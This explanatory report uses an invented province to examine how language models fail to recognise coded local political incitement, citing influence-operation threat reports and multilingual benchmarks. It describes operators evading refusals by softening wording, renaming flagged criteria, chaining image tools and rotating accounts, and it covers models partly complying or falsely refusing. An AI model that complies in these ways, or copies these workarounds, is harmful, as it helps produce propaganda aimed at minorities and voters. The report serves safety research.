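# Recognizing harmful local political narratives when a model lacks regional context

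## Harmful local political narratives and how a model can respond to them

A political narrative is a recurring story about who did what to whom in politics, supported by many separate claims. It is harmful when people spread it to deceive others, turn them against a group or keep them from voting. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write such material in seconds and also repeat it to someone who asked an innocent question. Their developers therefore train them to refuse some political requests and to answer others with corrections or qualifications. How well this works in a given place depends on regional context, the knowledge of a place's parties, events, grievances, laws and coded expressions that a local reader uses to understand a text. A model is likely to have the least regional context where people write in a smaller language, meaning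 one with little text in training data and few safety tests, however many people speak it.

### A slogan in Kesmara

Kesmara is an invented province with a river, two parties and a language that few people outside it read. Until 1958 a minority, the Ruvani, lived along the river's east bank. That spring a fire destroyed the provincial granary, rumours spread that the Ruvani had set it, and armed bands drove them over the border in nine days. The bands called this "cleaning the river". An inquiry later traced the fire to a faulty stove. Several hundred Ruvani families have since come back, and a tannery upstream now pollutes the river. In the current election, the Harvest Party, whose founders rode with the bands, is running against the Civic Union with posters that read "A clean river by spring".

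Suppose someone asks a chatbot for twenty short posts in Kesmaran built around the slogan. The slogan reminds local readers of the east bank, 1958 and the season in which the expulsion took place, and a Ruvani family would read the poster as a threat with a date on it. An outsider would see an environmental campaign with a deadline, and would naturally help by writing about fish, swimming children and volunteers with rubbish sacks. Those details make matters worse, because they help the party deny a meaning that everyone in Kesmara has understood. But the tannery is real too, and a schoolteacher organising a clean-up could paint the same five words on a banner and mean only the clean-up.

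### Claims, narratives and fair partisanship

A claim is a single statement that someone can check, such as "police arrested a Ruvani man near the warehouse that burned last month." A narrative is the story that such claims support. In this case, the story is that the Ruvani burn what others build, that the Civic Union shelters them, and that the province will be safe only when they are gone. Disproving the claim about the arrest does little to weaken the narrative, because another claim can replace it the next day.

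*Understanding and Countering Dis/Misinformation from a Multilingual and Minority Language Perspective* (Erdocia and Walsh, 2026) defines the two standard terms for false claims. Misinformation is false or misleading content that people share without intent to harm, and disinformation is false or misleading content that people create and spread deliberately, for political, financial or social ends. The party worker who makes up the arrest produces disinformation, while the grandmother who forwards it to her family spreads misinformation, even though the two messages may be identical.

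Manipulation is wider than either, since it doesn't require a falsehood. It means influencing people by methods that would stop working if people noticed them, such as a made-up fact, a hidden author, or a phrase that means one thing to supporters and another to the press. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, focuses on the hidden author. Its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or political outcomes by actors who conceal their identity or intentions. Under that definition, the words themselves can be unobjectionable. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably in China, whose operators posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills, alongside links to legitimate news stories.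 Many Americans hold that opinion, and the same comment from one of them would have been ordinary advocacy.

Partisan advocates are open about whose side they are on. A signed Harvest Party leaflet may say that the Civic Union wasted the bridge money and that its housing policy favours newcomers. The leaflet can be one-sided and unfair, and the Civic Union can answer it. Even a signed leaflet can be hard to classify, because "newcomers" may mean anyone who moved to Kesmara recently or may be another word for the Ruvani. A model sees only the conversation, which seldom shows who is really asking or where the text will end up. A reader with the regional context can recognise some harmful narratives from their wording, but others differ from fair argument only in who is behind them, which even a reader with local knowledge can't tell from the text.

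### Why outsiders miss them

Allusion is the most obvious difficulty. Zaghouani (2026) argues in *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* that the same words can serve as mobilisation, satire, coded dissent or institutional signalling, depending on local conventions and power relations. Zaghouani expects models to take irony and indirect speech literally, and to treat political concepts as equivalent across countries when they only look alike. For example, the political scientist Frederic Schaffer found during fieldwork in Senegal that Wolof speakers used *demokaraasi*, recognisably the word "democracy", to mean collective security and community solidarity more than a choice between candidates. Zaghouani draws on older research to explain why good translation would not prevent these mistakes, but does not measure how often current models make them.

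The difference can be a single word. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operation linked to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group. Most of the operation's output was in Persian, and it replaced the 2022 protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" with the group's own variant, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". Many foreign readers would take the variant for a loose translation of the original, but Iranians who follow opposition politics would recognize it as one faction's slogan.

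Nicknames work the same way. Suppose people in Kesmara who dislike the Ruvani call them "stokers", after the fire. A model can translate the word correctly without recognizing that it refers to an ethnic group. Recent events are also a problem, because a model that finished training before the warehouse burned lacks the information to explain why a joke about matches is suddenly common on Kesmaran social media.

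People lack regional context too, and operators exploit this. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes a hoax in Peru. Russian operatives said they had impersonated a regional education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Some Ukrainians admire Bandera for leading a drive for independence around the Second World War, but many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A school in Lima had little reason to know this history. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event, a Polish outlet reported on it, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera.

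The hardest case is a set of true facts arranged to mislead. Ruvani families have bought forty houses on the east bank, a warehouse there burned down, and the Civic Union's housing minister has a Ruvani wife. A fact-checker would pass all three claims, but a Kesmaran who reads them in that order would recognize the accusation against the minister. Anthropic found a commercial version of this technique in a network of about 70 fake news sites. Its operators used Claude to rewrite real news stories with opposite political slants for different audiences, to add a political angle to stories that had none, and to move stories into unrelated regions without their original context.

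### How a model comes to refuse

Developers first train a model to predict text, after which it will continue a threat about as readily as a recipe. They then give it safety training, which uses examples of conduct. People, or other models working from written guidelines, compare possible answers to the same request and mark the better one, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make answers of that kind more likely. For a request to invent a false polling date, the better answer is a refusal. Safety training produces a tendency rather than a list of banned topics, and this tendency extends to new requests insofar as the model represents them as similar to the examples. It may not extend to the Kesmaran slogan, which resembles many harmless texts about rivers and hardly any examples of incitement.

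Most developers add separate filters, often smaller models, that score the user's request, the draft answer or both, and block the exchange when the score passes a threshold. Companies also watch accounts over time, since a pattern of use can reveal an operation whose individual requests look harmless. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that are innocuous or abusive depending on context.

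Both layers rely heavily on English. Erdocia and Walsh call safety training "overwhelmingly English-centric" and warn that automated moderation built on data from dominant languages can leave harmful posts up and take legitimate ones down. They are summarizing the research literature and did not count any company's training examples, but what is known about human moderation is consistent with their account. According to internal Facebook documents they cite, about 87% of one platform's budget for classifying misinformation went to English-language content. Safety training partly carries over to other languages, though tests have found large gaps. Translating the examples would close only some of the gap, because an example about American voting machines would still concern American politics after being translated into Kesmaran.

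### Five responses and what they cost

The chatbot that was asked for twenty posts can comply, which is the right response if the schoolteacher is asking. But if the request comes from the Harvest Party, the chatbot will have written twenty versions of a threat in fluent Kesmaran, each mentioning fish.

A model can refuse. If the asker is the schoolteacher, this is a false refusal, in which the model declines a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. Where false refusals are common in a language, its speakers get a worse tool than everyone else. If the asker is malicious, refusing has varied effects. Anthropic describes a Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic whose operator asked Claude to name real people as militants, to draw security forces against them. Claude refused, and the operator fell back on claims from anonymous sources, which was still propaganda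 but did not give those people's names to the security forces. In a Malaysian case, the operator responded to refusals by negotiating milder wording and kept building toward the same capability. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), ChatGPT refused to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister for a user with ties to Chinese law enforcement, and the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without its help.

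Models also partly comply with harmful requests, doing most of the task but leaving out the worst detail. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports tests by the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, between February and August 2026. When the testers asked the image generator Runway for a picture of someone tampering with postal ballots, it produced the scene with ordinary mail instead. They then gave the picture to Google's Gemini and asked it to replace the mail with ballots, which it did. Twenty posts about cleaning the river that leave out the word "spring" would be even easier to repair.

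Flagging means answering while pointing out that a claim is false, disputed, loaded or used to incite. For someone who does not know what the slogan means in Kesmara, this is probably the most useful response, but only if the model is right. A model that flags the slogan by mistake tells a volunteer that their clean-up sounds like ethnic hatred. Even a sound correction can introduce new errors. In the Brennan Center's text tests, all six chatbots consistently declined to endorse well-worn falsehoods about American elections, yet Claude, while rebutting one, wrongly stated that officials count ballots only when party observers are present. It made this error even though American elections are extensively documented in English. A flag can also show a malicious user what to disguise. The operator in the Central African Republic had Claude draw up criteria for scoring radio staff. When Claude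 pointed out their political weighting, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept using them.

The model can ask what the posts are for and who will publish them. Answering takes an honest user half a minute. A dishonest user can lie, but the developer can then compare that answer with the user's later behaviour. The question is useless when a program is sending the requests and nobody will read it.

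Lastly, the model can say that it does not know Kesmaran politics well enough to tell whether the phrase has a history. This is accurate, and it leaves the decision to someone who may know better. But if the model adds this disclaimer to every request from a small place, people will stop reading it, and if the model then writes the twenty posts anyway, it has still complied with the request. Asking and admitting ignorance also share a weakness, because both require the model to first suspect that there is something it does not know.

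### Planted articles

Operators already use these models to get political content into news outlets. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) describes an Iranian operation built on seven invented journalists, all supposedly from Western countries. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), they placed almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026, at a faster rate after the war between the United States and Iran began. The operators used ChatGPT to pitch and polish the articles. Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized and covered international affairs, but according to Mina's *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (2026), one of the seven, the "American freelance writer" Ervin B. Hoskins, also had an opinion column in a small Florida newspaper. NPR adds that, among the campaigns OpenAI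 investigated, those that placed stories in established outlets seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

In an earlier case that came closer to local politics, OpenAI reported in February 2026 on a ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, who wrote long articles for African news websites. Many appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. Investigators could find no credible trace of him beyond 53 published articles. Most of the output praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States, but some took up local grievances, including court cases over British soldiers in Kenya and a German arms maker's subsidiary in South Africa. The operation's Facebook pages had few followers, but because of the articles OpenAI placed it at the low end of category 4 on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure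 of how far an influence operation spreads. Some operators may pay to have their articles published. OpenAI's *Operation "Sponsored Discontent"* (2025) describes a user, probably in China, whose Spanish-language articles ran on Peruvian, Mexican and Ecuadorian news sites, one of which labelled its article as sponsored.

In Anthropic's most local case, one man in the Gaibandha district of Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts and ran a program that requested invented Bengali news in fixed batches. It produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories in favour of the Awami League, which has been out of power since 2024. The stories accused the party's opponents of being foreign agents and of wanting Taliban-style rule, and were meant for video streams aimed at villagers with limited literacy. Anthropic mentions refusals in several of its other cases but none in this one. The models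 in its influence cases belonged to the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines, and the company stopped the activity between December 2025 and August 2026.

Such reports cover only the operations that a company caught, so they are weak evidence of how common the practice is. They are better evidence of what the operator and the model each contributed. In a Kenyan case, Anthropic found that the operator had settled the political message before using Claude, and wanted it to produce content in volume and make it look like spontaneous opinion. The man in Gaibandha had little need for a model to explain Bangladeshi politics to him. An operator who knows the place can get full value from a model that lacks local knowledge, but without that knowledge the model cannot recognize what it is helping with. Outsiders supplied some of the missing knowledge. Anthropic found the Central African operation after a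 tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian activity in the region, and OpenAI began looking into the Godsin articles after a lead from Meta.

A model needs four abilities to handle the request from Kesmara well. It has to understand Kesmaran well enough to follow a pun or a nickname. It has to know the region, including what happened on the east bank in 1958. It has to notice that this knowledge matters even when the user has mentioned only a river. Finally, it has to write an answer that helps the schoolteacher without helping the Harvest Party. A model can have any of these abilities and lack the next. For example, it may describe the expulsion accurately when someone asks about it and still write the twenty posts.

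## What models know about smaller places and their politics

A model can't connect the Harvest Party's poster with 1958 unless it encountered that connection in training. Of the four abilities, knowledge of a region is probably the easiest to measure, because a researcher can ask questions with known answers and count how many the model gets right. Recent scores are high for facts in English reference works and clearly lower for facts that circulate mainly among local people. Most of the facts that give the slogan its meaning circulate only in Kesmara.

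### Four kinds of fact

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) sorts factual questions by whether the answer depends on a place and by where a person could look it up. Region-agnostic questions, such as what tannery waste does to fish and most questions in mathematics, have the same answer everywhere.

A region-conditional question is one whose answer changes from country to country, such as what the voting age or the speed limit is. In Kesmara, such questions include when campaigning must stop before an election and whether the law on incitement covers posters. Questions about disputed history can also be region-conditional, since schools in different countries teach different versions of it. Students in Kesmara read in their textbook that the Ruvani left, while students across the border may read that armed bands expelled them.

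Region-anchored knowledge consists of fixed facts about one place that appear in widely available sources, including English ones. The name of Kesmara's capital would qualify, as would the expulsion itself if an English encyclopedia has an entry on it. Region-embedded knowledge also consists of fixed facts about one place, but people record them mainly in the local language or in specialised local sources. It typically covers folk customs, vernacular terms and minor historical figures. In Kesmara, it would include the facts that the bands called the expulsion "cleaning the river", that a "stoker" is a Ruvani, and that the Harvest Party's founders rode with the bands.

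A model that had only the region-anchored facts would know about the expulsion but not about the words that local people use for it.

### Accuracy by kind of fact

INCLUDE-2.0 is a test of more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages from 86 countries. Romanou and colleagues worked with native speakers to collect the questions from school and university exams, professional certification exams, and tests for local licences, such as driving tests. Each question has four answer options, so random guessing scores 25%. GPT-5.5 translated every question into English and assigned it to one of the four categories.

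The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models. The first four are commercial, and the others are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| Model | Region-anchored, original language | Region-anchored, English | Region-embedded, original language | Region-embedded, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4 | 81.7 | 75.2 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 72.5 | 63.4 |
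| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3 | 82.2 | 67.0 | 60.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.4 | 80.4 | 62.5 | 55.7 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 80.0 | 77.9 | 57.0 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 3.5-27B | 66.9 | 73.3 | 43.0 | 41.6 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 65.4 | 73.0 | 45.3 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 38.4 | 57.6 | 29.5 | 35.4 |

Every model the team tested did worse on region-embedded questions than on region-anchored ones. In the original language, the average drop was 14.5 points for the commercial models and 14.4 for the open-weight ones. Correct guesses make the drop look smaller than it is. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 83.3% on region-anchored questions and 67.0% on region-embedded ones, a drop of about 16 points. If it picked at random among four options whenever it lacked the answer, it could answer about 78% and 56% without guessing, a drop of 22 points. By the same rough estimate, Llama 3.1-8B could answer about 6% of the region-embedded questions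 in the original language without guessing.

The boundary between the two kinds is a matter of judgment, and GPT-5.5 drew it by estimating whether English reference works reliably cover a fact. Two human experts labelled a sample of 100 questions and agreed with GPT-5.5 on roughly four in five, about as often as they agreed with each other. GPT-5.5 was also one of the models tested, and it may have labelled some facts as obscure because they were missing from its own knowledge. That could exaggerate the drop, although Claude Opus 4.7, a model from another company, had a larger one.

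### Questions that models miss in both languages

A wrong answer in Twi can mean that the model lacks the fact or that it reads Twi badly. English translations of the questions help to separate the two. Romanou and colleagues called a question "knowledge-dark" if 23 models, taken together, did no better than chance on it in either the original language or English. These made up 13.6% of all region-anchored and region-embedded questions. The share was 34.2% for Ghana and 30.0% for Nigeria (more than 5,000 questions each), and 25.3% for Ethiopia (about 2,000). Qatar, Israel and Hungary also had high shares, but each had 259 questions or fewer.

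The team warns against using those percentages to compare how well models know different countries, because each country's questions come from different exams, on different subjects and at different levels. Most of the 23 models were open-weight, so GPT-5.5 may know some of the facts that the group as a whole missed.

On about half of Ghana's knowledge-dark questions, the models scored significantly below chance, so they were not simply guessing. They may share a mistaken belief about the subject, or the recorded answer may be wrong. For political content, a shared mistaken belief would matter more than ignorance, because a model would be unlikely to hedge when repeating it.

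Results for single languages can be far below the averages. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best overall score in the original languages, but it got only 23.3% of 993 questions right in Oromo, which tens of millions of people speak. The best model in Oromo, the small Gemma 3-4B, scored 27.0%, so no model did much better than guessing. Some low scores may reflect faulty questions, however. Gemini scored only 31.7% in Galician, which is surprising for a language so close to Portuguese.

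Translating a request into English would not help if the model lacks the facts in both languages. Someone has to supply them, either in training or through retrieval, which means finding outside documents and giving them to the model with the question.

### The language of the question

On questions that involve a region, all four commercial models scored 4.3 to 9.7 points higher in the original language than in English. Of the twenty open-weight models, all except Gemma 4-31B and Gemma 3-27B scored higher in English, by up to 11 points.

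One plausible explanation is that a model recalls a fact more easily in the language it learned it in, provided it is proficient in that language. A Kesmaran question about "cleaning the river" uses the same words as Kesmaran accounts of 1958, while an English translation might say "river clean-up" and lose the connection. A model with weak Kesmaran gains little from the original wording because it has trouble with the rest of the sentence.

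Region-agnostic questions offer a partial check, since they require the language but no local facts. Llama 3.1-8B scored 37.5% on them in the original languages and 53.8% in English. This gap of 16 points, compared with 6 on region-embedded questions, indicates that its trouble is mostly with language. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a commercial model, scored 5.6 points higher in the original language than in English even on region-agnostic questions, which suggests that the translations lost something or made some questions harder. Its advantage on region-embedded questions was 11.9 points. The difference of about 6 points could come from easier recall, and the same difference for the other three commercial models is between 5 and 8 points. Even this difference may partly reflect translation, because a folk term is harder to translate than an equation.

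Romanou and colleagues made a similar comparison for facts that a model can produce in English but not in the original language. They took the questions that a model answered correctly in English and calculated the share that it then got wrong in the original language, first for questions that involve a region (*D*<sub>spec</sub>) and then for region-agnostic ones (*D*<sub>agn</sub>). The difference

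Δ = *D*<sub>spec</sub> − *D*<sub>agn</sub>

estimates how much of the loss is specific to regional knowledge. For Qwen 3-32B, the shares were 32.7% and 26.9%, so Δ was 5.8 points, the largest value for any model. General difficulty with the language therefore accounts for most of these losses. Larger open-weight models were more accurate overall, but the team found no reliable evidence that their gap between English and other languages was smaller.

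In an earlier test, English was usually the best language even for questions about other countries. For *Do You Know About My Nation?*, Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,760 facts about nine countries, covering when leaders were born, when wars began, and where national parks and world heritage sites are. They wrote four versions of the question for each fact and translated them into seven languages. The resulting test, XNationQA, has 49,280 questions. They counted a fact as known in a language if the model answered at least three of the four versions correctly. For each model, they then divided the number of facts known in all seven languages by the number known in at least one.

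GPT-4's result was 63% for heritage sites, 47% for wars, 44% for parks and 28% for leaders. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 ranged from 8% to 21%. GPT-4 transferred facts better among English, German, Spanish and Russian, with results between 51% and 86%. To save money, the team gave GPT-4 only one version of each question, so its figures depend more on luck. The models were often more accurate about China, India and Japan than about Germany or Spain, even though they did worse in Chinese, Hindi and Japanese than in German or Spanish.

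Those models are old, and the results from *INCLUDE-2.0* suggest that facts now carry over between languages more often, though not always. GPT-5.5 answered 10.7% of the regional questions correctly in English but wrongly in the original language, and 19.2% correctly in the original language but wrongly in English. These figures compare two languages rather than seven, so they do not measure the improvement since GPT-4. Tanwar and colleagues also translated from English Wikipedia, so bad translations lowered the scores in other languages, whereas *INCLUDE-2.0* translated into English, where bad translations lowered the English scores. This may explain some of the reversal among the commercial models, but it can't explain the results of the open-weight models, most of which did better in English despite the translations.

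The direction of the gap matters to developers deciding whether a filter should translate Kesmaran posts into English before scoring them. Translation may well help a small open-weight model, but it could remove the wording that would have led GPT-5.5 to the right fact.

### Exams and recent events

Exam boards ask about settled matters. The collection has about 21,000 history questions and 7,500 in political science, but only 47 on journalism and the media, and few exams would ask about an ethnic nickname or last month's warehouse fire. Where history is disputed, the marking scheme usually follows the official account. A model could earn full marks in Kesmaran history by repeating the official claim that the Ruvani left of their own accord, and Romanou and colleagues warn that such a test rewards one authority's view over minorities' views. Each question also named its country and explicitly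 asked for a fact. The poster does neither, and models sometimes fail to use what they know when nobody asks for it.

*TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models recall recent events. It draws on the Wikipedia pages that list each year's notable events in a country, and covers 22 countries from 2015 to April 2025. DeepSeek-V3 read the news articles cited on those pages and wrote more than 23,000 questions and answers, counting translations into local languages. Models had to answer in their own words, with no options to choose from. DeepSeek-V3 also served as the judge model, the language model that scores other models' responses, and agreed with a human on 88.5% of a sample of 200 answers.

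The team tested nine models, and GPT-4.1 was the most accurate. Accuracy was at least 20 points lower for 12 of the 22 countries than for the United States. The largest gap was 41 points, in countries such as the Democratic Republic of Congo. A lack of recent training data did not explain the gaps, because nine countries were still at least 20 points behind when the team counted only events before 2023, which all nine models' training data should have covered. On those earlier events, the ranking of countries by accuracy was similar to their ranking by economic output (a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be an identical order) but only weakly related to their ranking by population (0.15).

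Language made less difference than country. In 10 of the 16 countries where the team also asked questions in a local language, average accuracy changed by less than 3 points. It fell sharply in Amharic (Ethiopia) and Tok Pisin (Papua New Guinea), though the Tok Pisin result is based on only about 60 questions.

The sample probably makes models look better informed than they are, because it includes only events that appear on Wikipedia. The United Kingdom has more than 4,000 questions, and the Democratic Republic of Congo has 288, half of them translations. The Congolese events in the sample are presumably among the country's best documented, and models still missed many of them. A rumour in one district, or the arrest of one man near a burned warehouse, would not be included.

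*TiEBe* also compared GPT-4.1 with the older GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 scored 14 points higher overall but only 2 points higher on events before 2023, so almost all of its lead came from its later training cutoff. Both models are well out of date by December 2026, so their absolute scores are weak evidence about current models.

### Which party cares more, and how much

Understanding a party often requires knowing how much it stresses an issue. Someone who reads that the Harvest Party "focuses on the river" may want to know whether the river takes up a page of its programme or half of it. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (Attia and Chudziak, 2026) tested this kind of knowledge with data from the Manifesto Project, whose researchers divide election programmes into short statements and assign each one to a policy area. The share of statements in an area measures how much a party stressed it, but not what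 the party wanted to do about it.

Attia and Chudziak tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large, on how strongly the four largest parties in Japan and the four largest in South Korea stressed ten issues. The questions were in English, and the models answered without search. For some questions, the models picked which of a country's four parties stressed an issue most and which least. For others, they rated how strongly a single party stressed an issue, on a four-level scale from "not really addressed" to "core priority".

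Models named the party that stressed an issue most in 58.1% of cases, compared with 22.2% for always naming the party that was most often correct. When they had to place one party on the scale, they chose the correct level 22.4% of the time, which is worse than the 37.9% from always choosing the lowest level. Counting neighbouring levels as correct raised their score to 58.8%, still below the 80.7% from always choosing the best single level.

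Most of the misplacements were too high. Models called an issue a moderate or core priority 72.2% of the time, but it was one in only 33.7% of cases. They overstated all the parties in much the same way, which preserved the parties' order. When Attia and Chudziak ranked the parties by the levels the models gave them, the ranking identified the correct party about as often as a direct comparison did. Their explanation is that writers constantly compare parties but seldom count the statements in a programme, so a model can learn that one party cares more about welfare than another without learning how much either cares.

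When the researchers put the correct levels for all four parties into the prompt, the models placed parties correctly 95.6% of the time, so they could understand and use the scale. But reading the answer in the prompt is much easier than finding it in a party programme. The result also doesn't rule out that models have a rough sense of the level but can't express it on a four-step scale.

The instructions told the models to say so if they weren't confident that they knew a party's platform. Claude Sonnet did this on 54.2% of the placement questions, Cohere's Command A on 15.3%, Mistral Large on 1.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash never. Claude Sonnet and Gemini had similar overall accuracy, at 20.8% and 25.5%, but Gemini missed by two or more levels on 43.7% of all questions and Claude Sonnet on only 2.8%. Claude Sonnet was right on about 45% of the questions it answered. A Kesmaran voter would be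 better off with Claude Sonnet, unless it also declines questions it could answer correctly, which the test didn't measure.

Attia and Chudziak included only the biggest parties in Japan and South Korea, which are rich countries with extensive coverage in English. They left out smaller parties because, in a pilot, models had too little reliable knowledge of them for a meaningful comparison. The parties of a province like Kesmara would have been left out for the same reason.

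### How well models predict each party's language

A model can also be less familiar with one party's way of speaking than with another's. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured this with perplexity, which expresses how badly a model predicts a text. If a text *t* has *L* tokens (words or parts of words) and the model gives the whole text the probability *P*(*t*), its perplexity is

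PPL(*t*) = 2<sup>−(1/*L*) log₂ *P*(*t*)</sup>

A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Measuring perplexity requires only texts with a known author, not questions or an answer key, so researchers can use it in languages for which nobody has written a test.

Lerner and Yvon compared ten models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families on party manifestos, national parliamentary debates and European Parliament proceedings, in a total of 37 languages. For manifestos in ten of the languages, they ranked five party families by how well each model predicted their text, after matching text lengths and adjusting for differences in how models split words. The best-predicted family in a language received 4 points and the worst received none, so a model that favoured no family would average 2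 for each. Social democratic parties averaged between 3.0 and 3.3 points, depending on the model. Nationalist and radical right parties averaged between 0.4 and 0.8, so they came last in most languages.

Models' accuracy does not rise or fall steadily from left to right. In Portugal, the radical left Bloco de Esquerda was among the worst predicted parties, along with the far-right Chega. In the European Parliament, models predicted the two largest groups best and did worse on the Greens and the liberals, but they did nearly as well on one small Eurosceptic group as on the largest two. Models also tended to produce worse translations for the parties they predicted badly.

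Five of the ten models were base models, trained only to predict text, and the other five were versions of the same models also trained to follow instructions. Perplexity across parties was almost identical within each pair, with correlations of .97 or more. Lerner and Yvon conclude that the differences between parties come from the first stage of training and are hardly affected by the second. If so, safety training by itself would do little to make a model more familiar with how a nationalist party in a small country talks.

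The results suggest that a model is likely to be less familiar with the Harvest Party's language than with that of a mainstream social democratic party, and that its translations of the Harvest Party may be worse too. They do not show that models fail to recognize nationalist slogans. A text can be hard to predict because it is badly written or unusual in style, and a reader may still understand it perfectly well. The texts were also formal, and the largest model had 70 billion parameters.

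### American elections in English and Spanish

Models can perform differently across languages even when they have a search tool and the subject is among the best documented in the world. In October 2024, an Associated Press report in Fortune (2024) described an analysis by two nonprofit newsrooms, which found that models made false statements about elections more often in Spanish than in English. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six newer models with web search switched on. They ran the tests in June 2026 for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. They asked about voting in ten American states, with 15 ordinary voters' questions for each state and five questions that contained a false or misleading claim. They asked every question in both English and Spanish.

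On the ordinary questions, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. GPT-5.5 fell from 89% in English to 82% in Spanish. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by 14 points and Grok 4.3 by 10, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark each fell by more than 20 points. Muse Spark answered only 38% of the Spanish questions fully and accurately. The team asked each model each question only once, so small differences between models mean little.

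About two thirds of the decline came from incomplete answers. The Spanish answers typically gave the core information but left out the deadline, the exception or the list of accepted documents, even though they were at least as long as the English ones. Literal translations sometimes confused two things, such as a polling place and a county election office. Outdated or wrong answers also rose from 12% to 18%. According to ISD, De la Fuente has attributed the gap partly to a shortage of sources in Spanish. The report itself emphasizes omission more than missing knowledge, and found that the models cited much the same mix of sources in both languages.

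Some omissions occurred in both languages and depended on how the question was asked. Utah asks postal voters for a four-digit identification number, but officials can still count a ballot without it by checking the signature. When the team asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about postal voting in Utah, nine mentioned the number, and only four of those explained that a ballot could still count without it.

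The language gap almost disappeared when a question contained a false claim. Models refuted 91% of these claims in English and 89% in Spanish. They did best on specific allegations of past fraud, which journalists and officials have already answered in detail, and worse on vaguer suspicions. Only Grok refuted the claim about "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. De la Fuente and colleagues call their results a best case and warn that they may not extend to new or very local claims. Fact-checkers usually haven't checked such claims yet, and in many smaller places they may never do so.

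## Failures of comprehension, of knowledge and of refusal

A model can mishandle a harmful request in Kesmaran because it understands the language poorly, because it understands the words but lacks local knowledge, or because it understands the request and has that knowledge but still does not refuse. Most safety tests count harmful responses without identifying their cause, so a model that barely understands Kesmaran can score as safer than one that understands it well.

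### Three ways to fail in Kesmaran

Suppose the Harvest Party asks for its twenty posts. In a comprehension failure, the model repeats the request back, switches to another language or writes about something else. The party gets nothing it can use, but neither does the schoolteacher when she asks for help with her clean-up.

In a knowledge failure, the model reads the slogan correctly but writes fluent posts about fish because it lacks the local facts behind the slogan. Models often lack such facts.

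In a refusal failure, the party worker says openly that the posts should frighten Ruvani families into leaving, and the model writes the posts even though it can identify who the Ruvani are.

A tester can tell the three failures apart with a few extra questions. If the model can't translate the request, the problem is comprehension. If it translates the request but can't explain what "cleaning the river" once meant, the problem is knowledge. A model that can do both and still writes the posts may not have connected the slogan with the history, so to test refusal fairly, the tester has to state the harmful purpose outright.

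Each failure also needs its own repair. Training on more Kesmaran text helps with comprehension, retrieval or training on local sources can supply missing facts, and safety training with Kesmaran examples addresses weak refusal. The wrong repair can make things worse. A model that learns better Kesmaran but not when to decline writes better copy for the Harvest Party, and if someone also gives it the facts about 1958, it can make the threat more precise. If a model lacks the facts, extra refusal training may only teach it to refuse every request about rivers.

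### 400 prompts in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin

Few studies measure understanding and harm on the same responses. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) measures both in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, which each have tens of millions of speakers. Red-teaming means deliberately making harmful requests to see how a model responds. The team used 400 English prompts, 100 each on hate and abuse, harmful instructions, political manipulation, and cultural stereotypes. They wrote 228 themselves and adapted the other 172 from existing English tests, replacing generic references with Nigerian institutions and ethnic groups. A Yoruba linguist corrected a machine translation of the prompts, while a native speaker translated them from scratch into Pidgin, which, unlike Yoruba, shares much of its vocabulary with English.

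All the prompts stated their harmful aim explicitly, so a model needed little regional context to see what the user wanted. The results therefore mostly concern comprehension and refusal.

The team gave all three versions to six models, none of them among the newest when the study appeared in October 2026. Two native speakers of each language judged whether each response was harmful, whether it was helpful and whether it showed that the model understood the prompt. A third person settled disagreements. A political response counted as harmful if, for example, it made up a statement by a real politician. The published rates come from a sample of 2,160 responses, or 120 for each model in each language.

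The main measures are simple shares of all the prompts in a language:

- refusal rate = *N*<sub>refused</sub> / *N*<sub>total</sub>
- attack success rate = *N*<sub>harmful</sub> / *N*<sub>total</sub>
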